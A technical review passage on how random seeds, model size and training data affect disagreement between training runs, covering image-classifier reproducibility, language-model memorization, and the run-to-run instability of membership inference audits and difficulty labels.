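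On the instances with the most extreme changes, nearly all mini models give one answer and nearly all large models give another, so runs of either size rarely disagree with each other. If accuracy on such an instance changes gradually with size, it must pass through 0.5 at some intermediate size, where two runs disagree about correctness half of the time. The same applies to a rare example that small models always get wrong and large ones always get right. Size would then change which examples runs disagree about, and the number of such examples could stay the same.

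Some evidence suggests that accuracy on an individual instance keeps changing in the same direction as models grow. Among instances on which the medium models had similar accuracy, those that had improved more from mini to medium tended to improve more from medium to large. The correlations were only between 0.03 and 0.33, or between 0.07 and 0.40 for three sizes that were closer together, so one can't predict much about a particular instance from a smaller model.

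### Decision regions at different widths

Somepalli and colleagues tested agreement on a much larger set of inputs, which they made by blending photographs. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through them in the space of possible images. Each point in this plane is a blend of the three. They ran two networks on 2,500 points in each of 500 such planes. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that both networks labeled the same way, so one minus this score is the disagreement rate on blended images.

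With standard training, ResNet-18 scored 83.7%, so two runs disagreed on about 16% of the blends. The same networks misclassified only 4.7% of ordinary test photographs, so two runs could disagree on at most 9.4% of those. These networks therefore disagreed more often on blends, many of which lie between classes, than on photographs.

Accuracy doesn't fully determine reproducibility. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was 75.5% accurate and had a reproducibility score of 75.1%. MLP-Mixer, which also isn't convolutional, was more accurate at 82.0% but scored only 66.5%. The training method also matters. An optimizer that favors weights that can change slightly with little harm raised ResNet-18's score to 87.2%, but its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

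The widest network that Somepalli and colleagues compared, a 28-layer ResNet with 30 times the usual width, was the most reproducible. To study the effect of width more systematically, they trained ResNet-18s with a width parameter $k$ from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size. They trained one set on correct labels and another on data with 20% random wrong labels, using the same wrong labels for every network.

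Reproducibility was high in very narrow and very wide networks and lower in between. With wrong labels, it dropped sharply at about $k=10$, where the networks could only just fit most of the training data. Test error peaked there and then fell again as width increased, a pattern known as double descent. Without wrong labels, reproducibility still dipped slightly, but test error did not peak. Changing the training sample instead of the initial weights gave a similar curve.

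At the dip, the planes broke up into many small regions with different labels, and those regions changed from run to run. A mislabeled training image typically lay just inside a region with its wrong label, close to the edge. In wide networks the regions were larger and smoother, and the mislabeled images lay near the middle of theirs. The average distance from a mislabeled image to the edge of its region increased with width while test error fell, so Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the peak in error came mainly from the unstable fragments rather than the regions around wrong labels.

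So a network can memorize thousands of wrong labels and still agree closely with other runs. A fifth of CIFAR-10's training set is 10,000 images, and the wide networks fitted almost all of the wrong labels. The other 80% of the labels are apparently enough to keep the runs similar, whereas runs trained on entirely random labels disagree about new images almost as much as possible. But the reproducibility score averages over random planes, so it doesn't show whether two runs draw the same region around a particular mislabeled image.

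The dip resembles what happens with depth. The average memorization score on CIFAR-100 peaked near the size at which networks began to fit all their labels. Somepalli and colleagues also cite earlier work on the variance between networks, which rises with size at first and then falls once networks have more than enough capacity to fit their data. Disagreement between image classifiers therefore seems to be highest in networks that can barely fit their training data. A study that compares only two sizes could find either more or less disagreement between larger networks, depending on which side of this point the sizes are on.

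### Newer and larger classifiers

Few experiments retrain today's much larger classifiers at several sizes, partly because of the cost. Researchers more often fine-tune a single pretrained model several times. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a classifier based on a model with 7 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as BERT-large. Runs that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 test items, while each made about 40 errors. The runs therefore shared more of their errors than those of a calibrated ensemble would, and they largely agreed on which items were hard.

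That experiment varied the amount of fine-tuning data, from fewer than 2,000 examples to 2,600, not the size of the model. More data seemed to reduce the errors steadily with the original seed, but with three new seeds the average error hardly changed, and each seed did best with a different amount of data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares a wider range of classification tasks and reports only a moderate correlation, 0.41, between the amount of training data and how consistent fine-tuned language models are across seeds.

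*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tests the effect of size more directly, using networks that read a table of labeled rows and then predict the labels of new rows without further training. Disagreement fell slowly as the networks grew. More pretraining data reduced it quickly at first and then much less. Over the upper part of the range, the disagreement rate between four independently trained networks fell from 9.1% to 7.6% in one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% in another. Most of the benefit of averaging the networks came from a small share of the test rows, and little came from rows they predicted confidently.

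## Language models trained from several seeds or data subsets

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text. A large language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and it can remain very uncertain how a passage continues even after training on it. Two runs can therefore make different predictions about text that was in both training sets, whereas image classifiers that fit all their training labels can differ in their final labels only on images outside the training set.

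Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives an example from Pythia, a family of openly published language models. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the training text, so a model that had memorized the passage would predict the next token with certainty. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, gave that token a probability near zero, and its prediction was about as uncertain as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens.

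Text is also more ambiguous than most photographs, because many different words can follow a phrase such as "challenges, like". A good model should spread its probability over them. Researchers usually compare the probabilities from two runs, since comparing only the most likely tokens would miss most of what the runs predict.

### A distance between predictions

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If two runs give token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ in the same context, it is

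$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} .$$

The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical, and large when the second run gives a low probability to tokens that were likely under the first. If one run gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the divergence is 2.5 bits. If the second run instead gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the divergence is 0.33 bits, although "cat" is the most likely word in both runs. If one run gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is only 0.001 bits, although the most likely word differs. KL divergence and the disagreement rate can therefore rank the same examples quite differently.

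### Runs become alike, then diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked this divergence through training in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used PolyPythia, an extension of Pythia with ten runs at each of its smaller sizes. Runs of the same size share their training text but differ in initial weights and data order. They compared the predictions of five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found that the divergence went through four phases.

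1. Until about step 16, all the networks give nearly the same probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the divergence between them hardly changes.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly become more alike. They are learning how common each token is, and they still ignore the context.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverge sharply. They have begun to use the context, and each run does so differently.
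4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster. The smallest models barely do it at all, and end up about as far apart as they were before training.

The predictions improve in all four phases, so runs can become more accurate and less alike at the same time. In the second phase, the runs agree because their predictions depend only on how common each token is. They all predict the same token in every context and are usually wrong, which could not happen in a calibrated ensemble.

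The fourth phase begins around when models form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads also stabilize training, but the only evidence so far is that the two events coincide. The pattern seems fairly general. Broadly the same phases appeared when Pythia models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT models also diverged and then slowly reconverged, although their published checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases.

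### Rare words and predictable words

Fehlauer and colleagues found that the similarity between runs varied with the token that actually came next. The runs stayed fairly close during the third phase where that token was common, but where it was rare they diverged strongly and ended up less alike than untrained networks. Runs also agreed better before function words such as "the", "she" and "of" than before nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are mostly common, but a regression that considered these properties together supported the same conclusions.

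Training runs that are less alike on rare words than untrained networks may still have learned something in common about those words. Untrained networks resemble each other because their predictions are all close to uniform. Once runs assign high probability to particular words, their predictions have more room to differ.

This result also concerns rare words, which are not the same as rare examples. A surname is a rare token, but it often follows an ordinary phrase such as "the report was written by". The runs may differ there because hundreds of surnames are possible, which makes the context ambiguous rather than atypical. Grouping by the next token can't separate ambiguous contexts from atypical ones.

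Difficulty alone only partly explains disagreement between runs. Runs agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for the trained models to predict, but agreement varied little among tokens with predicted probabilities from 50% down to less than 0.4%. As with the images that every classifier gets wrong, the hardest tokens did not clearly produce the most disagreement.

The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the sample of text is small and entirely English. The learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) also rose gradually at the start of training, which may have affected the early phases. Because the text was held out of training, the experiment can't show whether runs agree about text they have memorized.

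### Comparing runs on their own training text

Izzo made a similar comparison on training text, also with PolyPythia, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have no token in common.

Izzo compared each model with a fully trained run of the same size and with the training text. If a phrase occurs ten times in the training text and "the" follows it seven times, then "the" has a 70% probability after that phrase in the training text. A model that had memorized everything would match these frequencies exactly, because they give the lowest possible training loss.

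The distance between runs shrank as the models grew. For the model with 70 million parameters, two runs were further from each other, on average, than a run was from the training text. For the two larger sizes compared, runs were closer to each other than to the training text, and departed from it in much the same way. Izzo's interpretation is that each size has a typical prediction, to which every run adds noise, and that the noise matters less in larger models.

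The BERT classifiers seemed to show the opposite, since the seed accounted for a larger share of the errors in larger models. But a departure from the training text is often not an error. If a phrase occurs once in the training text, its continuation there has a frequency of 100%, but a good model should give that continuation a lower probability. The strings on which the 12-billion-parameter model departed furthest from the training text occurred a median of two times, compared with 3,573 for the whole sample. The model was usually uncertain how these strings continued, and was seldom confident in a different continuation.

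The sample also limits what the comparison can show about rare text. Almost all randomly chosen contexts would occur only once, so Izzo deliberately included many short and frequent strings. The comparison averages over all of them, so the average difference between runs could fall with size even if runs still differ on a group of rare strings.

Izzo's graphs follow a single run's predictions for individual strings through training. In the smallest model, predictions for all kinds of strings kept fluctuating. In the largest, two groups fluctuated most: frequent strings that the model fitted badly, and rare strings with a fairly predictable continuation, such as the error messages of computer programs. Predictions for rare strings with an unpredictable continuation hardly changed, because the model gave the right token almost no probability throughout training. If changing the seed has similar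 effects, the rare strings that runs disagree about most would be those with a fairly predictable continuation. This is a guess, since fluctuation within one run is not the same as disagreement between runs.

### Leaving documents out

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the memorization score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They replaced accuracy on a label with the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly given the true preceding text, and called the result counterfactual memorization. They took about two million documents from each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so every document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about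 300.

Feldman and Zhang's bound gives a typical error of at most 0.12 for such estimates here. The true error is probably much smaller, because the accuracy on a document averages over many tokens.

The models made 60 passes over their training documents, far more than is usual for language models, and their accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Even so, they correctly predicted only 44% of the training tokens on web pages, 48% on news and 66% on Wikipedia, compared with 28%, 31% and 50% on new text. The average memorization score is the difference between the two accuracies, so it was about 0.16 or 0.17 in all three collections, although Wikipedia was much easier to predict.

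The documents with the highest scores were mostly unusual in form, with text in capital letters, tables, lists, or several languages mixed together. One announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of particular events scored lower, such as an article about a suspended student in Texas, which scored 0.28. Automatically written articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because hundreds of similar articles remained when one was left out.

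Very hard documents also had low scores, unlike very hard images in classifiers that fit every label. Even models trained on these documents couldn't predict them, so the two accuracies differed little. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by the sum of the two accuracies and found the highest scores at intermediate difficulty. That peak is partly arithmetic, because two accuracies that add up to 0.2, for instance, can't differ by more than 0.2.

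Unlike the scores for interpolating classifiers, these scores can't be converted into disagreement rates, because two models that each predict half of a document's tokens correctly may get the same half right or opposite halves. The models also differ in both seed and training data, as in the image experiments.

### Two meanings of memorization

Research on language models more often measures verbatim memorization. Researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage, and the model continues it by always choosing the most likely next token. If the output matches the original exactly for a fixed number of tokens, usually 25 to 50, the passage counts as memorized.

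Repetition affects the two measures in opposite ways. A model can easily recite a passage that occurs a thousand times in its training data, but leaving out one copy barely changes the model. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual scores.

The passages that a language model memorizes verbatim are often highly typical of its data, even after obvious duplicates are removed, unlike most of the images that classifiers memorize. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) compared memorized passages with others that were about equally easy for a model to learn. On a collection of mathematical web pages, they counted how often the eight-token strings in each passage occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one large group of passages, the median count was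 about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others.

Exact matching also makes verbatim memorization sensitive to small differences between runs. If each run has a 99% chance of choosing the right token at every point in a passage, independently of the other points, it will complete 25 tokens without a mistake 78% of the time. In 35% of cases, one of two such runs would complete the passage and the other would not, even though they nearly always agree on any single token.

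### Completing passages that are no longer in the data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, in a single pass. Given the first 25 tokens of every document, the model produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the training text and trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

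The new model still completed 40% of the deleted passages. Some were well-known texts, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which remained in the data in slightly different versions. Others followed a template, like the standard notice on a genealogy website, with only the surname changed. Liu and colleagues tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with a memorized passage. The strictest filter removed almost a third of the training text. Even then, the model completed about 1% of the passages, mostly alphabets, numbered lists and other patterns that a model can continue without having seen the particular case.

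To find out how much of this was chance, Liu and colleagues took three of the filters and trained the model five times on the same filtered text from each. The percentages in the table are shares of what the first run completed.

| What the filter deleted | Completed by run 1 | Also by run 2 | By all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token passages | 60,742 | 49,606 (82%) | 34,185 (56%) |
| Text sharing 20 consecutive tokens | 12,066 | 8,916 (74%) | 5,897 (49%) |
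| Text sharing 10 consecutive tokens | 3,923 | 3,330 (85%) | 2,666 (68%) |

The number of completed passages was fairly stable, ranging from about 60,000 to 66,000 with the exact filter, but the passages themselves varied between runs. For 16% of all the deleted passages, one of the first two runs completed the passage and the other did not. If each run had picked its passages at random, this figure would have been 48%. All five runs completed far more passages in common than chance would produce, but these made up only about half of what any single run completed.

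Liu and colleagues describe the shared passages as a "core set" toward which the overlap begins to converge. But the overlap was still shrinking when they added the fifth run, which removed 9% of the passages that the first four had in common. The size of such a core depends on how many runs one compares, as it does for the images that every classifier gets right.

The overlap was highest under the strictest of these three filters, which left mainly simple patterns. That makes sense if runs agree where the remaining data determine the answer. An alphabet has only one continuation, and most runs produce it. If only altered versions of a legal notice remain in the data, several continuations are possible, and whether a run reproduces the original wording can depend on the seed.

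Some of the disagreement may be trivial, because the comparison counts only exact matches. With the exact filter, the first run came within five token changes of the original for 54% of the passages but matched 40% exactly. Two runs may therefore be counted as disagreeing on a passage when their outputs differ only by a comma.

### Do two runs memorize the same passages?

The repeated runs show how seeds affect passages that have been deleted, but not how much two runs would agree about passages that are still in the training text. Liu and colleagues took their list of memorized passages from one run on the full text and didn't repeat that run. A second run on the same text would presumably have failed to complete some of the 151,598 passages because of its different seed. The drop from 100% to about 40% therefore combines the effect of deleting the passages with the effect of training again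 with a different seed, and we can't tell how large each effect is.

The direct test would be to train twice on the same full text, list the passages each run reproduces, and compare the lists. PolyPythia suits this test because it has ten runs per model size on the same text, so it would also show whether the overlap changes with size. Izzo and Fehlauer et al. used these runs to compare predicted probabilities, not lists of memorized passages. Their results suggest that runs of larger models should overlap more, but that inference isn't safe because small differences in probability can add up over 25 or 50 tokens.

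Fine-tuning provides some indirect evidence. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on a million passages at a time and counted a passage as memorized if the model could complete 50 tokens of it afterward but not before. They repeated some of the runs with three seeds. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters fine-tuned on computer code, the share of memorized passages was 3.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. This doesn't establish that the runs memorized the same passages, because the experiment with deleted passages shows that the count can stay nearly the same while the passages change.

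They could also predict which passages a model would memorize before fine-tuning it. Their classifier used only the text and the original model's response to it, such as how much a single training step on the passage improved the model's prediction of that passage. Given one passage that was memorized and one that wasn't, the classifier ranked the memorized one higher at least 90% of the time in most of their tests. They could not have done this if the seed of the fine-tuning run largely determined what the model memorized.

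But such a score depends mostly on easy comparisons, because most passages are far from being memorized. Of the 1% of code passages that the classifier ranked most at risk, the 1.5-billion-parameter model memorized 59%. The other 41% had looked just as likely to be memorized. The seed may have determined some of these outcomes, and the rest may reflect differences between passages that the classifier did not detect. All these runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they had less opportunity to diverge than models trained from scratch.

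### Larger models recite more

Verbatim memorization grows with model size. Liu and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same text:

| Parameters | Memorized passages |
|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 |
| 774 million | 116,270 |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 |

Each doubling in model size added roughly 30,000 passages. Memorization can grow faster with size after fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the share of memorized passages rose as a power of model size. A tenfold larger model memorized about 2.5 times as many passages from chatbot conversations, 2.7 times as many from computer code and 6.8 times as many from general web pages. With only five model sizes, the first two estimates are imprecise. For code, the 95% confidence interval on the exponent runs from 0.15 to 0.72, so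 a tenfold larger model could memorize anywhere from 1.4 to 5 times as many passages.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth et al., 2025) reports that small models mostly recite repeated or predictable text, and that the additional passages larger models recite are disproportionately rare ones, with few copies in the training data. If runs also differ most on rare text, this additional memorization could depend more on the seed than the memorization that large and small models share. None of the studies above tests this directly, and the runs in which rare words caused the most divergence were all of small models.

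Larger models memorize most of what smaller ones do. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest and largest Qwen models on the same data, the largest memorized 93 to 95% of the passages that the smallest did, along with many others.

This overlap between models of different sizes does not show that memorization hardly depends on the seed. Suppose that a small model memorizes 1,000 passages out of a million, and a large one memorizes 4,000, including 950 of the small model's. The small model's passages are clearly not a random selection, or the large model would have memorized only about four of them. But a second run of the small model could also have 950 of its 1,000 passages among the large model's 4,000 and share none with the first run, because the 4,000 can include both sets of 950.

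We can infer even less about the large model from the overlap. Two of its runs might both memorize the 950 passages and agree on all of the other 3,050, or on none. Those 3,050 matter for the effect of size, but comparing a large model with a small one can't show how consistently the large model's runs memorize them.

### Size and learning rate

The learning rate can also distort comparisons between model sizes. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models memorize private details during fine-tuning, such as names and email addresses in student essays. On the essays, the largest model memorized the most when all sizes used the same learning rate. With a lower rate, it memorized the least. A higher rate led to more memorization even among models with the same training loss, so the difference wasn't only due to how far training had progressed.

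The point at which training stops also affects how memorization varies with model size. When training continued long after predictions for new text had stopped improving, larger models memorized more, as in earlier work. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped training each model at the point where it best predicted new text, they found no consistent effect of size. Larger models still memorized more of the medical cases, but on the essays, the ranking of model sizes by memorization changed with the learning rate.

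This doesn't overturn the results on verbatim memorization. The models in this part of the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the scores measured how well one can distinguish private details in the training data from similar details in held-out text. A model can make a phone number slightly more likely without being able to recite it. But Borkar and colleagues used one learning rate for all their Qwen models, and growth might be slower with a rate tuned for each size. Similarly, if larger models train at lower learning rates, runs with different seeds may become more alike because of the lower rate rather than the models' size.

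The rarity of the private details had a clearer effect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added a few examples to a training set of 2,000 ordinary ones. Each added example asked for a random four-digit number, which the model could only memorize. The fewer of these there were, the more strongly the model memorized each one. When they made up 1% of the training set, or 20 examples, the model memorized them far more than when it trained on those 20 alone. This was because predictions for the ordinary examples kept improving for several epochs, so training continued and the model saw the 20 numbers again in each additional epoch.

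Their score resembles a comparison between two runs. They split the data into halves, trained a model on each, and measured how much more probability a private detail received from the model trained on it than from the other model. Averaged over all the training text, this difference equals the gap between training loss and test loss. But for a single detail, the two models may also differ because of their seeds, and one pair of models isn't enough to distinguish this noise from memorization. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that the noise will be largest for rare words, and many private details are rare words.

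## Per-example audits whose verdicts change from run to run

Some audits label individual examples as "exposed", "memorized" or "too hard". Privacy auditors use such labels to find the records that most need protection, and developers of language models use them to choose training problems. When a model is retrained on the same data with a different seed, the labels change, often for a large share of examples. They may change because what a model memorizes depends on its seed, or because the audit itself involves chance, and few studies separate the two causes.

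### Testing whether a model trained on an example

A membership inference test is meant to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. One of the strongest is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which uses the same comparison as the memorization score.

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models train on any given example.
2. Measure each reference model's loss (prediction error) on the example. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on it and another to those that didn't.
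3. Measure the loss of the model under audit, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
4. Flag the example as a member of the training data if this ratio is above a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only a chosen share of non-members, called the false positive rate.

The memorization score is an average over many runs. LiRA gives a verdict on one particular model, so a different seed can change it.

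### Retraining one language model 127 times

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. One experiment followed about 16.8 million examples, each in the training data of 64 models on average. For models that had trained on a given example, the membership inference test gave an average probability of membership of only 0.543, where 0.5 would be a guess. The standard deviation of this probability between models was typically 0.143 for a single example, and it was above 0.2 for many examples. These models had trained on different random halves of the data, so the variation isn't due to the seed alone.

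In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 302 million parameters 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 documents, changing only the seed that sets the order of the data. They tested all 127 models with the same set of reference models. The test was stable overall, ranking a random member above a random non-member 75.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between runs.

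The verdicts on individual documents were much less stable. Hayes and colleagues measured each document's flip rate, which is the probability that two runs give it different verdicts. This is the disagreement rate $d(x)$ with two classes, "member" and "non-member", so it equals $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of runs in which the test flags the document. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the test flagging each of these documents in 52 to 75 of the 127 runs. Another 21.4% of members had flip rates above 0.4 but below the coin-flip range. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections were still statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

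The order of the data may explain part of this. In a smaller model that passed over its data once, the test detected documents from the end of training more easily than earlier ones. A document that comes late under one seed can come early under another, and the model may largely forget it by the end. More passes over the data make the test much stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters and about 500,000 documents, the chance of ranking a member above a non-member rose from 60% after one pass to nearly 100% after 13. A test that detects every member gives the same verdicts in every run, so changes in verdict probably become rare in models that see their data many times.

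The most detectable documents tended to be long and contain unusual words, which fits the idea that models memorize atypical examples. The documents whose verdicts change from run to run are a different group. For a typical one, the two bell curves overlap so much that small differences between runs determine the verdict. As with image classifiers, the runs disagree most about the intermediate cases.

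### Model size and the amount of data

Larger models weren't consistently easier to test. The table shows how often the test ranked a member above a non-member when training text grew in proportion to model size.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member ranked higher | 59% | 70% | 68% | 69% | 55% | 65% | 55% |

When Hayes and colleagues instead gave every model the same 8.3 million documents, detection rose steadily with model size. The amount of data per parameter therefore seems to matter more than size itself.

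With the same amount of data, detection rates also varied more between repetitions for larger models, and coin-flip verdicts were more common at 302 million parameters than at 140 million. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. There is also reason to expect instability to rise and then fall as the test gets stronger. A weak test misses most members in every run and a nearly perfect one detects them in every run, so verdicts can change often only when the test's strength is between these extremes.

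### Repeating the whole audit

Studies of repeated audits usually compare the sets of flagged examples with the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two audits flag 100 examples each and share 80 of them, the index is 80/120, or 0.67, which makes the agreement look worse than the 80% overlap does.

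Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated a LiRA audit of CIFAR-10 twelve times with identical settings. Each audit trained 256 networks on random halves of the data and tested every network against the others. An image counted as vulnerable if the test correctly flagged it in at least one of the 128 networks that had trained on it. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the sets of images flagged by pairs of audits had an average Jaccard index of about 0.5. The twelve audits together flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 were flagged every time, which gives an index of 0.076. The twelfth audit was still flagging images that no earlier audit had.

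The list would keep growing even if every image's vulnerability stayed the same, so this growth doesn't show that each network memorizes different images. Suppose an image has a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a flag in any network trained on it. One audit then has a 12% chance of flagging the image, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of twelve audits will flag it.

The strict threshold adds more noise. Each network has about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of these is a quarter of an image, so the threshold depends on the few most extreme non-members. Jebreel and colleagues found that this threshold varied much more between networks than one set at 0.1%.

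The ranking of images by vulnerability changed less between audits than the list of flagged images did, with an average rank correlation of 0.835. When an image in one audit's top 1% dropped out of that group in another, it was still in the top 3% about 70% of the time. Small shifts near a cutoff can change many labels, as with difficulty scores for training images.

The twelve audits varied the networks, their training subsets and the test's reference models all at once. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated only the test, with new seeds for its reference models and other components. They kept the audited model fixed, so what it had memorized was the same each time. Even so, the average Jaccard index between repetitions was below 0.4 for the six tests that involve chance. The seventh compares the model's loss with a fixed threshold,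 so it always gave the same result.

Most of this noise came from how the auditor shuffled and divided the data for the reference models. Also varying the reference models' initial weights changed the index by at most 0.05. Using more reference models reduced the noise only slightly.

Wang and colleagues' repeated tests of one unchanged model agreed with each other no better than Jebreel and colleagues' audits of retrained models did. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a false positive rate of 10% and counted flags differently. But the repeated tests show that the Jaccard index between audits can be low even when what the model memorized hasn't changed.

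### Evaluating the same model twice

Separating noise from the effect of the seed requires measuring both in the same experiment. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured both for difficulty labels in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts mathematical problems and a program rewards correct answers. They trained a 500-million-parameter model from five seeds on 1,023 problems and labeled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts.

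With 32 attempts per problem, the sets of hard problems from two different seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.751. Chakma and colleagues then evaluated a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) twice, changing only the randomly sampled answers. The index was 0.798. Subtracting each figure from 1 turns it into a measure of disagreement, and the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{1 - 0.798}{1 - 0.751} = \frac{0.202}{0.249} \approx 0.81 .$$

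Resampling one model's answers therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds. With 128 attempts, the figure was 74% (0.123 / 0.166), though this comparison used only one pair of seeds.

The remaining 19% isn't exactly the seed's share, because Jaccard indices don't add up in this way. Disagreement rates do. If one model gets the label "hard" on a problem in a share $q_1$ of evaluations and another in a share $q_2$, the probability that they get different labels is

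$$q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1) \;=\; \underbrace{q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)}_{\text{evaluation noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{(q_1-q_2)^2}_{\text{difference between models}} .$$

The first part is the average disagreement of each model with itself, and only the second depends on how the models differ. If the sets of hard problems are about the same size, the indices at 32 attempts imply that noise accounts for about 79% of the disagreement, close to the simpler estimate.

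Labels are noisiest for problems near the cutoff. A problem that the model solves exactly 10% of the time gets the label "hard" in 60% of evaluations with 32 attempts, so two evaluations disagree 48% of the time. Two evaluations of a problem with a 2% success rate disagree less than 1% of the time. Chakma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how many attempts a reliable label needs. Eight attempts per problem would give an index of about 0.63, and 40 would give 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take an estimated 242, which is beyond the range they tested.

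Combining labels from several seeds doesn't necessarily help. An earlier study by Chen, He and Zhao identified a group of "unlearnable" problems by combining labels across runs. When Chakma and colleagues applied that rule to their five runs, it selected 74 problems. A looser rule for excluding problems that never earned a reward selected 228 from the same runs, while single seeds gave between 145 and 150. Requiring every run to agree favors problems far below the cutoff, so the set shrinks as runs are added. The problems in the original group did improve more slowly, at about a third of the rate of those classed as learnable, so a difference between groups can be real even when the label on any one problem is unreliable.

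These labels measure what a model can solve, not what it has memorized, so the figure of 81% doesn't carry over to membership tests.

### The control for seed-specific memorization

Showing that different seeds lead models to memorize different examples requires evidence that two runs on the same training data disagree more than two measurements of the same run. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) argues for keeping the training data fixed when measuring the risk to one record, and proposes varying only the initial weights.

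Even then, a difference between runs may have nothing to do with memorization. One run may have a lower loss on a surname because it memorized the document, or because it predicts surnames better in general. Runs that never trained on the document can help distinguish these explanations. If their losses on it vary as much from seed to seed, the variation among the runs that did train on it isn't evidence of seed-specific memorization.

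Claims about a single model need a similar comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that the false positive rate is how often the test would flag an example across training runs that excluded it. Estimating this rate directly requires retraining. The paper allows exceptions, such as examples with a randomly chosen marker or a model that reproduces the text itself.

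The experiment with 127 language models meets part of this standard. The data and reference models stayed the same, and computing a model's loss on a document involves no sampling, so the changes in verdicts came from differences between the models. But Hayes and colleagues didn't compare how much losses varied with and without training on each document, so some of the changes may reflect general differences between runs. They considered keeping one model and retraining the reference models, which would have measured the test's own noise. They expected similar instability but didn't run the experiment because of its cost.
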